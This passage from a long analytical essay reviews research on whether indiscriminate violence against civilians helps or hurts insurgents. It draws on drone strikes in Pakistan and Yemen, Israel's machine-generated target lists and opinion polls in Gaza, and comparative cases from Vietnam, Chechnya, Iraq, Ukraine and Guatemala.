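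These figures are hard to reconcile. Four attacks a day for a week after each of 420 strikes comes to nearly 12,000 attacks. If that was 16 percent of the total, Pakistan had about 18 attacks a day for eleven years, whereas the seven tribal agencies together averaged less than one a day in Johnston and Sarbahi's data. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, a working paper, uses cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base as instruments and also finds a short-run rise in suicide attacks across the country.

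Weather may be a poor instrument for drone strikes because it may also directly affect when militants attack. If militants stayed indoors on clear days, as bin Laden advised, they may have postponed attacks until the sky clouded over. More attacks would then follow clear days even if the strikes on those days had provoked nobody. This is a greater problem for clouds than for wind.

The conflicting results may also both be right, because the researchers counted attacks in different places. Johnston and Sarbahi, like Mir and Moore, measured violence in or near the area under the drones, where militants were hiding. Mahmood and Jetter measured it everywhere in Pakistan, and most of the country is more than 150 kilometres from the tribal areas. Drones could have suppressed militant activity in Waziristan, where 93 percent of the strikes fell, while angering sympathisers in distant cities.

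There is some evidence of such anger. After strikes, a leading Pakistani newspaper's articles about the United States became more negative, anti-American protests increased, and more people searched Google for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". These searches don't show that people joined armed groups, though, and Mahmood and Jetter acknowledge that not every such search reflects a wish to radicalise.

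Attacks may rise after a drone strike for reasons other than anger. *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, in Political Science Now, summarises a study by Rigterink, who collected accounts of 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015, of which 137 targeted a particular leader. Whether such a strike killed the leader seems to have been largely a matter of luck, so Rigterink compared groups whose leader had died with groups whose leader had escaped. The groups that lost their leader carried out 48 to 70 percent more attacks in three of the next six months. Both sets of groups had been through a strike, so anger about drones in general cannot explain the difference. Rigterink suggests that new leaders struggle to control their fighters. Killing the intended target may therefore leave civilians facing a less disciplined organisation.

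### What residents of North Waziristan said

In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, Shah (2018) tested the claim that drone strikes radicalise local people. In 2015 he interviewed 147 adults from North Waziristan, including tribal elders, reporters, lawyers, businessmen, rights activists and local party leaders (Shah, *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth*, Dawn). Many supported the strikes, and Shah found no evidence that the strikes had much effect on militant recruitment in the district or in Pakistan generally.

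In a review, Butt (2019) welcomed Shah's article as an exception in a debate that often generates "more heat than light". Tahir and Ahmad rejected its assumptions and accused Shah of attacking a straw man. Shah replied in Warscapes that he had examined the common version of the argument, in which civilian deaths lead people to join terrorist groups and retaliate against the United States.

Shah's interviews are good evidence that, contrary to what outsiders had often assumed, not everyone living under the drones hated them. They are weaker evidence about recruitment. Militants were killing tribal elders, so the elders he interviewed had their own reasons to welcome strikes on militants. The lawyers and party leaders he spoke to were unlikely to include people who had joined an armed group. The interviews with former insurgents in Chechnya have the opposite flaw, because they left out people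 who had stayed at home.

### How the Americans chose their targets

The drone campaign was less selective than its reputation. Mahmood and Jetter distinguish "personality strikes", which target a known individual, from "signature strikes", which target people whose behaviour resembles that of militants. A signature strike needs no specific intelligence about the person, so it could kill a man of military age because the people he was with made him look like a militant. Even careful surveillance failed to detect two hostages held by al-Qaida, an American and an Italian, and a strike killed them in January 2015.

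For personality strikes, the Americans relied on paid or willing informers in the tribal areas and on tracking mobile and satellite phones. Militants responded by killing people they suspected of spying. This is the same contest over information that Condra and Shapiro described in Iraq, except that these informers had no friendly soldiers nearby to protect them. Johnston and Sarbahi considered whether strikes had reduced militants' killing of civilians only by frightening informers into silence, which left fewer spies to punish. They think not, because the strikes continued for years and would have been hard to sustain without information. They add that phone tracking made informers less necessary and made civilians' denials of having talked more believable.

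An article in War on the Rocks, based on interviews across the tribal areas, reports that residents who supported the strikes when interviewed had opposed them at first and changed their minds between 2009 and 2011. The Americans bought better drones and hired more analysts and linguists in those years, and their targeting became more accurate. If better accuracy changed residents' minds, they were reacting to selectivity, as Kalyvas predicts. But the interviewees were recalling opinions from about a decade earlier. Militant attacks had also risen steeply between mid-2007 and early 2009, which could have made residents more willing to support any enemy of the militants.

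*Does Insurgent Selective Punishment Deter Collaboration?* notes in its introduction that evidence that a victim was targeted for a specific act is rare without extensive fieldwork. Residents near a drone strike could often judge for themselves whether the dead man had been a militant. People elsewhere in Pakistan had to rely on newspapers and militant propaganda, so the same strike could look selective in the next village and indiscriminate in Lahore. This may partly explain why Shah's interviews and the national data on anger disagree.

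### Phone records from Yemen

People living near drone strikes behaved as if they were in danger even when the strikes killed only militants. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) used over 12 billion call records from Yemen, covering nearly half of its adults, to track movement around 74 American strikes between 2010 and 2012. On the day of a strike, people who made a call within 15 miles of it travelled 24 percent further than usual. About 4,500 of them, or 5 percent, left the area, and roughly a quarter of those were still away after a month.

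People fled even after strikes that killed no civilians, though more fled when civilians had died. Movement had been normal in the days before the strikes, so people were probably not already fleeing something else. However, the strikes peaked in 2012 while the Yemeni army was fighting to retake territory from al-Qaida, and some people may have left because they expected a ground battle.

*Hidden Costs of Precision*, a 2026 article by the same researchers for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, compares the drone strikes with five other attacks in Yemen, including bombings and a factory explosion. After those attacks, only 1.7 percent of people nearby left. The researchers suggest that drones cause "anticipatory fear" because people cannot see the weapon and it can return without warning. Mir and Moore found that fear of drones hampered militants in Pakistan. The Yemeni records suggest that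 this fear also affects people who are not targets and cannot tell from the ground whom a drone is watching.

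## Gaza since October 2023: mass bombing with machine-generated target lists

Since October 2023 the Israeli army has used software to list suspected militants and buildings in Gaza as targets, and its bombing and ground war have killed more than 74,000 people. The lists named individuals, as did those used for some American drone strikes, but a great many of the dead were not on any list. The main evidence on how civilians responded comes from wartime opinion polls. These are weaker evidence than the village-by-village comparisons from Vietnam and Chechnya, because the war reached almost everyone in Gaza and left few unaffected people for comparison.

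### The war and the death toll

Gaza is a strip of coast between Israel and Egypt where about 2.2 million people lived before the war. Hamas, an Islamist movement with an armed wing, won the Palestinian elections of 2006 and took full control of Gaza by force in 2007, so it was both the local government and the irregular force that Israel set out to destroy. On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed 1,200 people by Israel's count, and the attackers took some 240 hostages, according to The Irish Times' *West Bank/Gaza poll* (2023).

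Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion. The invasion spread from the north to the centre and south and reached Rafah, on the Egyptian border, in May 2024. A truce in late 2023 lasted about a week, and one agreed in January 2025 lasted a little over two months. In October 2025 the two sides accepted a ceasefire under a plan from President Trump, but Israeli strikes have continued.

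By November 28, 2026, the war had killed 74,790 people in Gaza and wounded 176,336, according to health officials quoted in Qatar News Agency's *Death Toll from Israeli Aggression Against Gaza Rises to 74,790* (2026). The dead were about one in 30 of the prewar population. Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire* reports that 1,705 of them died after the October 2025 ceasefire. Searchers recovered another 851 bodies in the same period, so the total probably still excludes people under the rubble.

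These figures come from Gaza's Health Ministry, which belongs to the Hamas government and does not separate fighters from civilians. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research (PSR), a polling institute in the West Bank, described most of the dead as women and children in *With humanitarian conditions in the Gaza Strip worsening, support for Hamas declines* (2024), when the toll stood at about 30,000. PSR's surveys also suggest losses on this scale. In October 2025, 51 percent of the Gazans it polled said the war had killed at least one member of their family.

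### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about the software comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call that drew on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. It searched surveillance data for traits that known members shared. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit gave examples of traits that such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones and addresses. Displaced families also change addresses often as they move between shelters.

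The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings that militants might be using. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically". The army used a third system, Where's Daddy?, to learn when a man on Lavender's list had gone home, often to his family.

The army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to a militant group. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the reasons for each name. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that it had sometimes allowed more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

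If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the army had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. But the permitted number of civilian deaths mattered more than this error rate. If ten strikes each kill the marked man and 15 others, and one of the ten men is not a militant, then nine of the 160 dead are militants, or 5.6 percent. A perfect list would raise that to only 6.3 percent. The limit of 15 was a maximum, and many strikes must have killed fewer people, but even a perfect list could not make such strikes selective for the people who lived with the targets. Unlike Israel's punitive house demolitions during the second uprising, which destroyed a family's home, these strikes often killed the family.

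The Israeli military disputes this account. In April 2024 it said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike and do not carry it out if the harm would be excessive.

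The military accepts that a database of suspects existed, so the dispute is mainly about how much officers relied on it. The officers Abraham quotes were describing the first weeks of the war, while the military was describing its rules, which busy officers may not have followed. Only the army has the records that could settle the dispute, such as the scores, the approvals and the names of those killed in each strike.

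Gazans could not see how the target lists were made, but they could see who had died. Staying out of Hamas did not protect people from a strike on a neighbour who was on a list. Kalyvas argues that civilians react to what they believe about the killing. In a March 2024 PSR poll, 94 percent of Palestinians said Israel was committing war crimes.

### Two territories and nine surveys

PSR (also abbreviated PCPSR) has interviewed people face to face in Gaza and the West Bank throughout the war. Israel has bombed the West Bank, the larger Palestinian territory, far less heavily than Gaza. The Palestinian Authority, dominated by Hamas's rival Fatah, governs parts of the West Bank.

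The table shows the share of people in each territory who named Hamas as the party they support, and the share who said its decision to launch the October 2023 attack was correct. The figures up to October 2025 are from PCPSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (96)* (2025). The August 2026 figures are from The Jerusalem Post, and the October 2026 figures are from a Taiwanese news report, 洪 (2026), *民調：巴勒斯坦人對哈瑪斯的支持率持續下降 約53%支持兩國方案*.

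| Survey | Supports Hamas, Gaza | Supports Hamas, West Bank | Attack correct, Gaza | Attack correct, West Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 38% | 12% | – | – |
| December 2023 | 42% | 44% | 57% | 82% |
| March 2024 | 34% | 35% | 71% | 71% |
| June 2024 | 38% | 41% | 57% | 73% |
| September 2024 | 35% | 37% | 39% | 64% |
| May 2025 | 37% | 29% | 37% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 41% | 32% | 44% | 59% |
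| August 2026 | 33% | 18% | – | – |
| October 2026 | 27% | 13% | – | – |

Support for Hamas in Gaza hardly changed during the two years of heaviest bombing, staying between 34 and 42 percent. Most surveys included only about 440 Gazans, so a six-point difference between two surveys could be due to chance. In the West Bank, support almost quadrupled at the start of the war. The late 2023 interviews there took place while Israel was freeing West Bank prisoners in exchange for hostages, and PSR thinks the releases helped Hamas. By October 2026, support had returned to its prewar level in the West Bank and was 11 points below its prewar level in Gaza.

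Opinion of the attack changed much more in Gaza. Approval fell from 71 percent in March 2024 to 39 percent in September, and the share of Gazans who expected Hamas to win the war fell from 56 to 28 percent over the same months. Between December 2023 and March 2024, more Gazans had come to expect a Hamas victory, and the share who wanted Hamas to rule Gaza after the war had risen from 38 to 52 percent. PSR called this the most counterintuitive finding of its March survey, given how much Gazans were suffering. In the West Bank, expectations of a Hamas victory fell during those months, and the share who wanted Hamas to rule Gaza fell from 75 to 64 percent.

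The pattern would make sense if people lean toward whichever side they expect to control their area, as Kalyvas's theory of territorial control suggests. People may also be more willing to praise an armed group they think will still be there next year.

### Why support fell after the ceasefire

Support for Hamas in Gaza and the West Bank fell from 35 percent in October 2025 to 19 percent a year later, even though the war's death toll had dropped from about 6,000 a month in its first five months to about 125 a month after the October 2025 ceasefire. Arab Center Washington DC's *Reading Palestinian Polls—and Misreading Palestinian Politics* argues that the war's toll cannot explain the fall, because support should then have been lowest when the bombing was heaviest. It attributes the fall to Hamas's new leadership, and above all to that leadership's readiness to accept some form of disarmament.

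Some figures fit the argument that people abandoned Hamas for giving up the fight. In October 2025, 78 percent of West Bankers opposed disarming Hamas even if that would keep the war from returning, compared with 55 percent of Gazans, and support for Hamas then fell further in the West Bank. But in PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026), the share of Palestinians who thought armed struggle was the best route to a state had also fallen, from 41 to 27 percent in ten months. People who left Hamas because it stopped fighting should not have lost faith in fighting at the same time. The timing of the fall in support is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people may rally behind their own side during a bombardment and weigh their losses afterwards.

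In October 2026, support for armed resistance in Gaza was 37 percent, up from 21 percent two months earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Support for 'armed resistance' grows in Gaza, Hamas popularity drops*, and PSR attributed the rise to continuing Israeli strikes. Support for Hamas in Gaza fell from 33 to 27 percent over the same period. If PSR is right, the strikes produced a backlash that did not benefit Hamas.

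### Whether the answers can be trusted

In August 2024 the Israeli army published documents that it said its soldiers had found in Gaza. According to the army, they showed that Hamas had falsified the results of PSR's March 2024 survey, and that only about 31 percent of Gazans, not 71, had approved of the October attack. PSR maintains that nobody can intercept or manipulate its data, because each interview goes straight from the interviewer's tablet or phone to a server that only its researchers can open.

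This protects an interview once it is finished, but it can't stop an interviewer from inventing one. Another reason to doubt that Hamas rewrote the whole survey is that it showed support for Hamas in Gaza falling from 42 to 34 percent, which a Hamas official would hardly have wanted to publish. Still, the 71 percent figure is an outlier, since PSR found 57 percent both three months earlier and three months later. Approval in Gaza falls from 57 percent to about 40 even without the March survey.

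Fear of Hamas is harder to account for, because PSR asked about Hamas directly and worked only in areas without Israeli troops, where Hamas could still punish people. Lyall and colleagues used a method in Afghanistan that doesn't reveal any individual's opinion, but nobody seems to have tried it in Gaza. In March 2024, PSR's interviewers also stayed out of the besieged north, where hunger was worst.

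Measured support for Hamas depends heavily on who asks and how. The Tony Blair Institute commissioned Zogby Research Services to interview 426 Gazans in April and May 2025 (TBI 2025). Fewer than 4 percent wanted Hamas to govern Gaza immediately after the war, down from 7 percent in the summer of 2024. In PSR's spring 2025 survey, 37 percent of Gazans supported Hamas.

People can support a party without wanting it to govern a ruined territory that Israel will keep attacking as long as it does. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because in March 2024 PSR asked who should control Gaza after the war, and 52 percent of Gazans chose Hamas. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen from 52 to 7 percent in a few months, so differences in the answer options or interviewers must account for much of the gap.

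The polls agree more closely on the direction of change. Support for armed resistance among Gazans fell from 10 to 4 percent in Zogby's surveys between 2024 and 2025. In PSR's surveys, which asked about the best means of ending the occupation, it fell from 56 to 31 percent between June 2024 and May 2025. According to i24NEWS's *Poll*, the Jerusalem Media and Communication Centre found in 2026 that most Palestinians in the two territories thought the October attack had harmed their national interests.

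### No unbombed part of Gaza

Even honest survey answers would not show how the bombing changed opinion, because Gaza has no unbombed group for comparison. By October 2025, 72 percent of Gazans said that someone in their family had been killed or injured. About half had moved between shelters four times or more, so a researcher could not easily compare heavily and lightly bombed neighbourhoods either. The surveys also miss the dead and anyone who has left Gaza.

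The West Bank is the closest thing to a comparison group. Between September 2023 and October 2026, support for Hamas fell by 11 points in Gaza and rose by one in the West Bank. Subtracting one change from the other, as Lyall did with Chechen villages, would suggest that the war reduced support for Hamas by 12 points among the people it hit hardest. The same calculation for October 2025 gives a reduction of 17 points, although support in Gaza had risen slightly by then.

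Neither number is a good estimate of the bombing's effect. Gazans had lived under Hamas for 16 years and might have turned against it because of how it governed or because it started the war. The West Bank was not at peace either. The Israeli army forced tens of thousands of people out of three refugee camps there, and the share of West Bankers who felt safe fell from 48 to 15 percent in two years. West Bankers also watched the bombing of Gaza on television, and their anger probably explains part of the early surge. Drone strikes in Pakistan also seem to have angered people far from the places they hit.

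### Protests and recruits

In the spring of 2025, crowds of Gazans also publicly demanded that Hamas give up control of Gaza. The Algemeiner's *Half of Gazans Support Recent Anti-Hamas Protests, New Poll Finds* (2025) reports that major clans backed the protests, that protesters called Hamas terrorists, and that Hamas threatened them. In PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (95)* (2025), 48 percent of Gazans supported the demonstrations and 50 percent opposed them, while only 14 percent of West Bankers supported them. Most Gazans also believed that outsiders were behind the protests, which would have discouraged people unsure whether it was safe to join.

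In Lyall's account, villagers begin to turn on insurgents through petitions. The protests resemble those petitions, but Gazans did not go on to side with Israel.

In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that by American estimates Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost, though the American government did not publish its method. If that is right, Hamas was not much smaller after 15 months of bombing, despite losing a great many fighters. This does not show that the bombing made people more willing to join. A young man with no school or job might join for pay, food or protection as well as revenge, and, as Kalyvas and Kocher warn, the size of a rebel force also depends on how many recruits it can arm and feed.

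### Blaming Hamas and siding with Israel

PSR asks people in its surveys whom they blame most for Gazans' suffering, and the share of Gazans naming Hamas rose from 9 percent in March 2024 to 21 percent in October 2025. In Zogby's survey, 92 percent of Gazans held Hamas responsible for the situation and 93 percent held Israel responsible. Zogby's figure for Hamas is much higher largely because its respondents could blame both sides.

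People who stopped supporting Hamas did not turn to its enemies. Support for Fatah was 24 percent in both October 2025 and August 2026, and 44 percent of Palestinians said neither Fatah nor Hamas deserved to lead them. In October 2026, 69 percent of Gazans thought Israel should withdraw before Hamas disarmed. There are no public records of tips to the Israeli army like those American forces kept in Iraq and Afghanistan, so nobody outside the army knows whether Gazans became more willing to inform.

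PSR's surveys do measure something close to assurance. In August 2026, 72 percent of Palestinians believed that if Hamas disarmed, Israel would resume the war rather than withdraw. People who expect that have little reason to press Hamas to give up its weapons, even if they dislike Hamas. They had also heard an American president propose moving Gazans to Egypt and Jordan, and PSR reported that Israel had begun planning for it. Kalyvas's theory covers perpetrators who want to rule the survivors, and many Gazans had reason to doubt that Israel did. In May 2025, about half of Gazans said they were willing to ask Israel to help them emigrate.

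## Why the cases point in different directions

Bombing helped insurgents in South Vietnam, while shelling reduced insurgent attacks in Chechnya, and wider research on repression is also divided. In *Backlash*, Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025) reviewed 91 articles on how people respond to government repression, most of them from leading political science journals between 2004 and 2023. Of the 58 articles on protest, violence and other dissent, about 60 percent found that repression increased dissent, 26 percent identified conditions in which repression deterred it, and the rest found both effects. Of the 33 articles on public opinion, about 58 percent found that repression reduced support for the government, and 42 percent found that support held steady or rose.

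The 60 percent figure probably overstates how common backlash is, because the articles were found by searching for the words "backlash" or "backfire". They also cover everything from protest bans to war. Titova and colleagues point out that hidden repression makes both deterrence and backlash hard to measure.

The table compares the main studies of wars and occupations in which many of the victims had done nothing to provoke the violence.

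| Place and study | Perpetrator and violence | Outcome | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam, Kocher and colleagues | United States, bombing | Control of hamlets | 3 months | Insurgents gained |
| South Vietnam, Dell and Querubin | United States, bombing | Guerrilla squads, attacks, local government | Up to 3 years | Insurgents gained |
| Chechnya, Lyall | Russia, shelling | Insurgent attacks | 90 days | Fewer attacks |
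| Chechnya, Souleimanov and Siroky | Russia, shelling and reprisals | Revenge, from interviews | 6 months or more | Retaliation |
| Iraq, Condra and Shapiro | Coalition, mostly accidental killings | Insurgent attacks | 1 to 5 weeks | More attacks |
| Iraq, Condra and Shapiro | Insurgents, mostly accidental killings | Insurgent attacks | 1 week | Fewer attacks |
| Afghanistan, Lyall | United States, airstrikes | Insurgent attacks | 90 days | More attacks |
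| Soviet Ukraine, Rozenas and Zhukov | Soviet government, famine | Help for partisans, votes, protests | 80 years | Obedience only while Moscow could punish |
| Western Ukraine, Rozenas and colleagues | Soviet government, deportation | Attacks, then votes | Immediate, then 60 years | Fewer attacks, then fewer pro-Russian votes |
| Gaza, PSR | Israel, bombing and ground war | Opinion polls | 3 years | Hamas eventually lost support, Israel gained none |

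### Control or attacks

Kocher and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Lyall's partly because they measured control and he counted attacks. Suppose insurgents regularly attack patrols from an army post in a village, and the army shells the village. Angry villagers begin to hide the fighters and warn them of patrols. The post becomes so dangerous that the army abandons it, and attacks fall to zero because no soldiers are left to attack.

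Suppose a village has four insurgent attacks a month, and the attacks stop after the army shells it because the insurgents have taken control. In a similar village that the army did not shell, the four attacks a month continue. Lyall's method would credit the shelling with preventing those attacks, while an American adviser in Vietnam would have recorded that the insurgents had won the shelled village. The method can also mistake an army's gain for a loss, because attacks may rise when an army moves into territory that the insurgents used to hold unopposed.

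This can't be the whole answer. Dell and Querubin found that bombing brought more guerrilla squads and probably more attacks, so counting attacks in Vietnam would also have suggested backlash. Most of the hamlets they studied were fairly secure, and there were still government officials and militiamen there for the Viet Cong to attack. The example also fits Chechnya poorly. The insurgents had given up open fighting by the time of the strikes, so they probably did not take over many villages within 90 days.

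Lyall's own work on Afghanistan is the clearest evidence against this explanation, because he counted attacks there too and found the opposite: they rose after American airstrikes. Either the wars themselves differ in some way, or the airstrikes hit places where attacks were about to rise anyway.

### Insurgents who depend on their neighbours

Kocher and colleagues also suggest that the kind of insurgency matters, because villagers can escape collective punishment only if they can together expel or influence the insurgents. Chechen fighters were mostly local men in small bands, so their neighbours may have been able to influence or resist them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so a hamlet that defied its local cell would have had to face the whole organisation.

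The Taliban, with a refuge in Pakistan, fit this explanation. So does occupied Greece, where German reprisals stopped working once the partisans had a strong organisation.

But local ties can also work against the perpetrator. A band from one village is made up of residents' sons and brothers, whom Chechen custom obliges to take revenge. Villagers may have had more influence over such fighters than Vietnamese farmers had over the Viet Cong, but the fighters also had more personal reasons to keep fighting. To know which mattered more, researchers would need records of villagers pressing Chechen fighters to stop, and Lyall had none. Kocher and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility.

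### The amount of violence

Zhukov argues that moderate violence provokes backlash, but that violence above an extreme threshold makes civilians submit. Nearly the reverse happened in Vietnam and Chechnya. The Viet Cong gained from very heavy bombing, while the much lighter Russian shelling in Lyall's data reduced insurgent attacks.

Chechens and Vietnamese farmers both had reason to fear what else an army could do to them. The war in Chechnya killed at least 15,000 civilians, and Dell and Querubin cite a Vietnamese government estimate of more than two million civilian deaths between 1954 and 1975. This weakens a possible defense of the threshold, that each shell reminded Chechens of the army's capacity for violence even though the shelling was a small part of the war.

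Within South Vietnam, heavier bombing was also associated with stronger insurgent control. In one of Kocher and colleagues' models, a hamlet that the Viet Cong fully controlled was 11.5 percentage points more likely to remain so after ten sorties than after none. The estimated effect was larger when they counted only bombs within 1.5 kilometres of a hamlet's centre, and smaller when they counted those within 2.5 kilometres. But the model assumes that each additional sortie has an effect in the same direction, so it could not show whether the effect reversed at some point. Dell and Querubin note that their study, too, cannot show what firepower on a nuclear scale would have done.

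Extreme violence was associated with submission in Soviet Ukraine. But the Soviet government kept police and party officials there for decades afterwards, so the number of dead may have mattered less than the perpetrator's continued presence.

### How long people had to react

Differences in how long researchers tracked reactions help explain why Lyall disagrees with Souleimanov and Siroky about Chechnya. They don't explain why Chechnya differs from Vietnam, where Kocher and colleagues found a gain for the Viet Cong within three months of the September bombing. In Iraq the reaction came within a week.

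Some reactions take longer than others. An Iraqi who was angry with the Coalition could stop reporting bombs the same day. Condra and colleagues found an increase in Afghan attacks that, by Dell and Querubin's account, lasted from six weeks to six months, long enough for insurgents to gain recruits. A Chechen who wanted revenge had to find out who had killed his brother and wait for an opportunity. Ukrainians who hated Moscow had to wait for it to lose the power to punish them. A study of the first three months will therefore include most changes in informing but miss much of the revenge.

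Years of bombing do not seem to have worn down resistance in South Vietnam either. Kocher and colleagues report that, in separate work, Kocher found that the total bombing a village had received since 1965 strongly predicted insurgent control in mid-1971, even after accounting for an earlier measure of control. But planners may have kept bombing the villages they thought most hostile, which could explain the correlation.

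### Whether anyone could protect them

The explanation that fits the most cases is that civilians move toward whoever can keep them alive. Indiscriminate violence therefore brings submission only if the insurgents cannot shelter people and the perpetrator spares those who give in.

The Viet Cong often had bunkers and warning of raids, while American leaflets threatened people without offering them a believable way to stay safe. Gaza met only one of the two conditions. Hamas could not shelter people from the bombing, but most Palestinians did not believe that Israel would withdraw if Hamas disarmed. Gazans eventually turned away from Hamas without turning toward Israel.

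Guatemala is a useful test because indiscriminate violence by the same army, fighting the same insurgents among the same people, drove civilians both toward the army and away from it. The war lasted from 1960 to 1996. International Crisis Group cites a UN commission's estimate that 200,000 people died, most of them killed by the security forces in Maya communities in the highlands.

In *Between Two Armies in the Ixil Towns of Guatemala*, the anthropologist Stoll (1994) argues that the Ixil, a Maya people in the western highlands, supported the guerrillas because they were caught between two armed forces, not because they wanted a revolution. Ixils call this "living between two fires". According to his earlier Cultural Survival article, *The Land No Longer Gives*, the guerrillas, who came from elsewhere in Guatemala, recruited few Ixils until the army began indiscriminate reprisals. Ixils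 then joined them in large numbers, and for several years the reprisals backfired.

In early 1982 the army launched an offensive, and the guerrillas could not protect their supporters from it. Soldiers killed thousands of people and destroyed every rural settlement. The survivors hid in the mountains, and over the following years the army captured most of them or forced them to surrender. By the late 1980s it controlled about 90 percent of the Ixil population. It had moved people into guarded settlements and made the men serve without pay in patrols against the guerrillas.

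Kocher and colleagues cite Stoll's book as an argument that brutal reprisals against whole communities were effective, but this describes only the second phase. Stoll (1999) says in *Rigoberta Menchu and the Last-Resort Paradigm* that even in the first phase, much of the population fled to the coast, held back or went over to the army instead of joining the guerrillas.

The army gained compliance, but nearly everyone in the Ixil towns resented the patrols. Further south in the same department, where no guerrillas remained, thousands of men in 1988 and 1989 asserted their right to refuse to patrol. Ixils told Stoll that they could not do the same because four guerrilla columns were still active nearby. If the patrols stopped, they said, guerrillas would come to buy supplies and the army would start killing suspected collaborators again. Joining a patrol gave a man a way to show that he was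 obeying, which Chechen villagers had never had under shelling.

Stoll interviewed people who still lived under the army, and he acknowledges that fear of the army or distrust of the interviewer can affect what people in a repressed town say. He checked their accounts against other sources, and another researcher, Paul Kobrak, heard similar things from the K'iche', a neighbouring Maya people. But the K'iche' also had to serve in army patrols, so they had similar reasons to be cautious. Stoll accepts that refugees in Mexico and people still with the guerrillas were more militant.

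The army also killed many more people in 1982 than before, as the threshold argument would require, and then occupied the area. The effect of losing protection in Guatemala therefore cannot be fully separated from the effects of the amount of violence and the occupation. Sullivan (2012) uses local records from Guatemala's truth commission in *Blood in the Village* to argue that the state carried out massacres to remove threats and extend its control over territory. If so, the army often killed people in places it meant to take over, and its garrisons might have kept those places quiet without a massacre.

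Researchers may also judge protection by hindsight, concluding that insurgents could not protect people because those people gave in. A better test would record which villages had shelters and warning systems before an army attacked them, then compare what happened. None of the studies in the table did this.

### Who did the killing

In Iraq, attacks and tips moved in opposite directions depending on whether the Coalition or the insurgents had killed civilians. The perpetrator's identity affected how people reacted there, but that does not mean outsiders always provoke backlash. Russian soldiers in Chechnya and Americans in Vietnam were both outsiders, yet their violence had different effects. The Guatemalan army was the army of the villagers' own state, and its reprisals still drove people to the guerrillas before 1982.

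Guatemalans could also blame the guerrillas. The guerrillas killed Luis Arenas, the owner of a large coffee plantation called La Perla, for what he had done, and claimed that his assembled workers had cheered. Several of the workers later denied it. The guerrillas also ruined people who depended on Arenas. The plantation went bankrupt, and its permanent workers lost their pay and sided with the army. In 1982 men from La Perla helped soldiers carry out the worst massacres that the Ixil suffered.

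A perpetrator's identity may matter most once the fighting slows and somebody has to govern. In the Ixil towns, the army appointed local men as its military commissioners, and Ixils also led the patrols and won control of the town hall in Nebaj. Russia ruled Chechnya through the Kadyrovs. Such allies can punish more selectively than an outside army, and they spare people from obeying a foreigner in daily life. Local rule does not remove the grievance, however, and some Chechens are waiting to take revenge on Kadyrov.

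### Anger, organising and learning

Each of these explanations assumes something about why people resist, and researchers seldom test those assumptions. Ritter and colleagues found that articles on backlash usually attribute it to anger, to changes in how easily the opposition can organise, or to what people learn from repression about the government or its opponents. Most articles assert a cause without measuring it. For instance, an article might show that a government's approval fell after a crackdown without measuring whether people were angry.

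Ritter and colleagues built a formal model to separate the causes. A bystander joins the opposition if the benefit she expects from taking part outweighs the drawbacks. Repression can change that expected benefit through her anger, the effort she expects from activists, the further repression she expects, and what she learns about the government's strength. The total effect is the sum of these four changes.

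Suppose an army shells two villages where the limit starts at 10 (these figures are also invented). In each village, anger raises the limit by 3, greater effort by activists raises it by 1, and the prospect of more shelling lowers it by 2. In the first village, the insurgents disappear and people conclude that the government is winning, which lowers the limit by another 4, to 8. In the second, the insurgents regroup quickly, so the limit falls by only another 1, to 11. A woman in the first village whose cost of joining is 9 would have joined before the shelling but now stays at home, while a woman in the second whose cost is 10.5 would have stayed at home but now joins.

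People in the two villages are equally angry, but a researcher who counted recruits might conclude that the shelling had angered only one of them. Anger that doesn't lead people to join could also reconcile the interviews about revenge in Chechnya with the fall in attacks. Even in the model, anger leads people to join only if taking part relieves it.

In a real war the four effects may not simply add up. In *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, Schnakenberg and Wayne model conflict between groups and find that when one group is more prone to anger, it is more aggressive, but the groups also learn less about each other's preferences. As a result, the other group responds less aggressively when things go badly.

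People within one community may also react in opposite ways. Sullivan and Davenport (2017), in *The rebel alliance strikes back*, followed members of the Republic of New Africa, a black-nationalist group in the United States. Members who personally experienced repression became more likely to take part in later challenges to the authorities, while those who did not withdrew. Although these were committed activists facing a police campaign rather than farmers under shellfire, the same split could occur in a Chechen village. A dead man's brothers might seek revenge while their neighbours keep away from the insurgents. Attacks could then fall at first and rise later even if nobody changed their mind.

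Reviews of wartime violence offer no general answer. Balcells and Stanton (2021), in *Violence Against Civilians During Armed Conflict*, concentrate on why armed groups harm civilians rather than on the effects. They sort the causes into international, domestic, subnational, organisational and individual ones, and call for theories that connect them. These causes also matter for the effects. Foreign weapons, for example, can make an army more willing to bomb a village and can also help the insurgents survive the bombing. Researchers who leave out foreign support may then mistake an effect of the weapons for an effect of the bombing.

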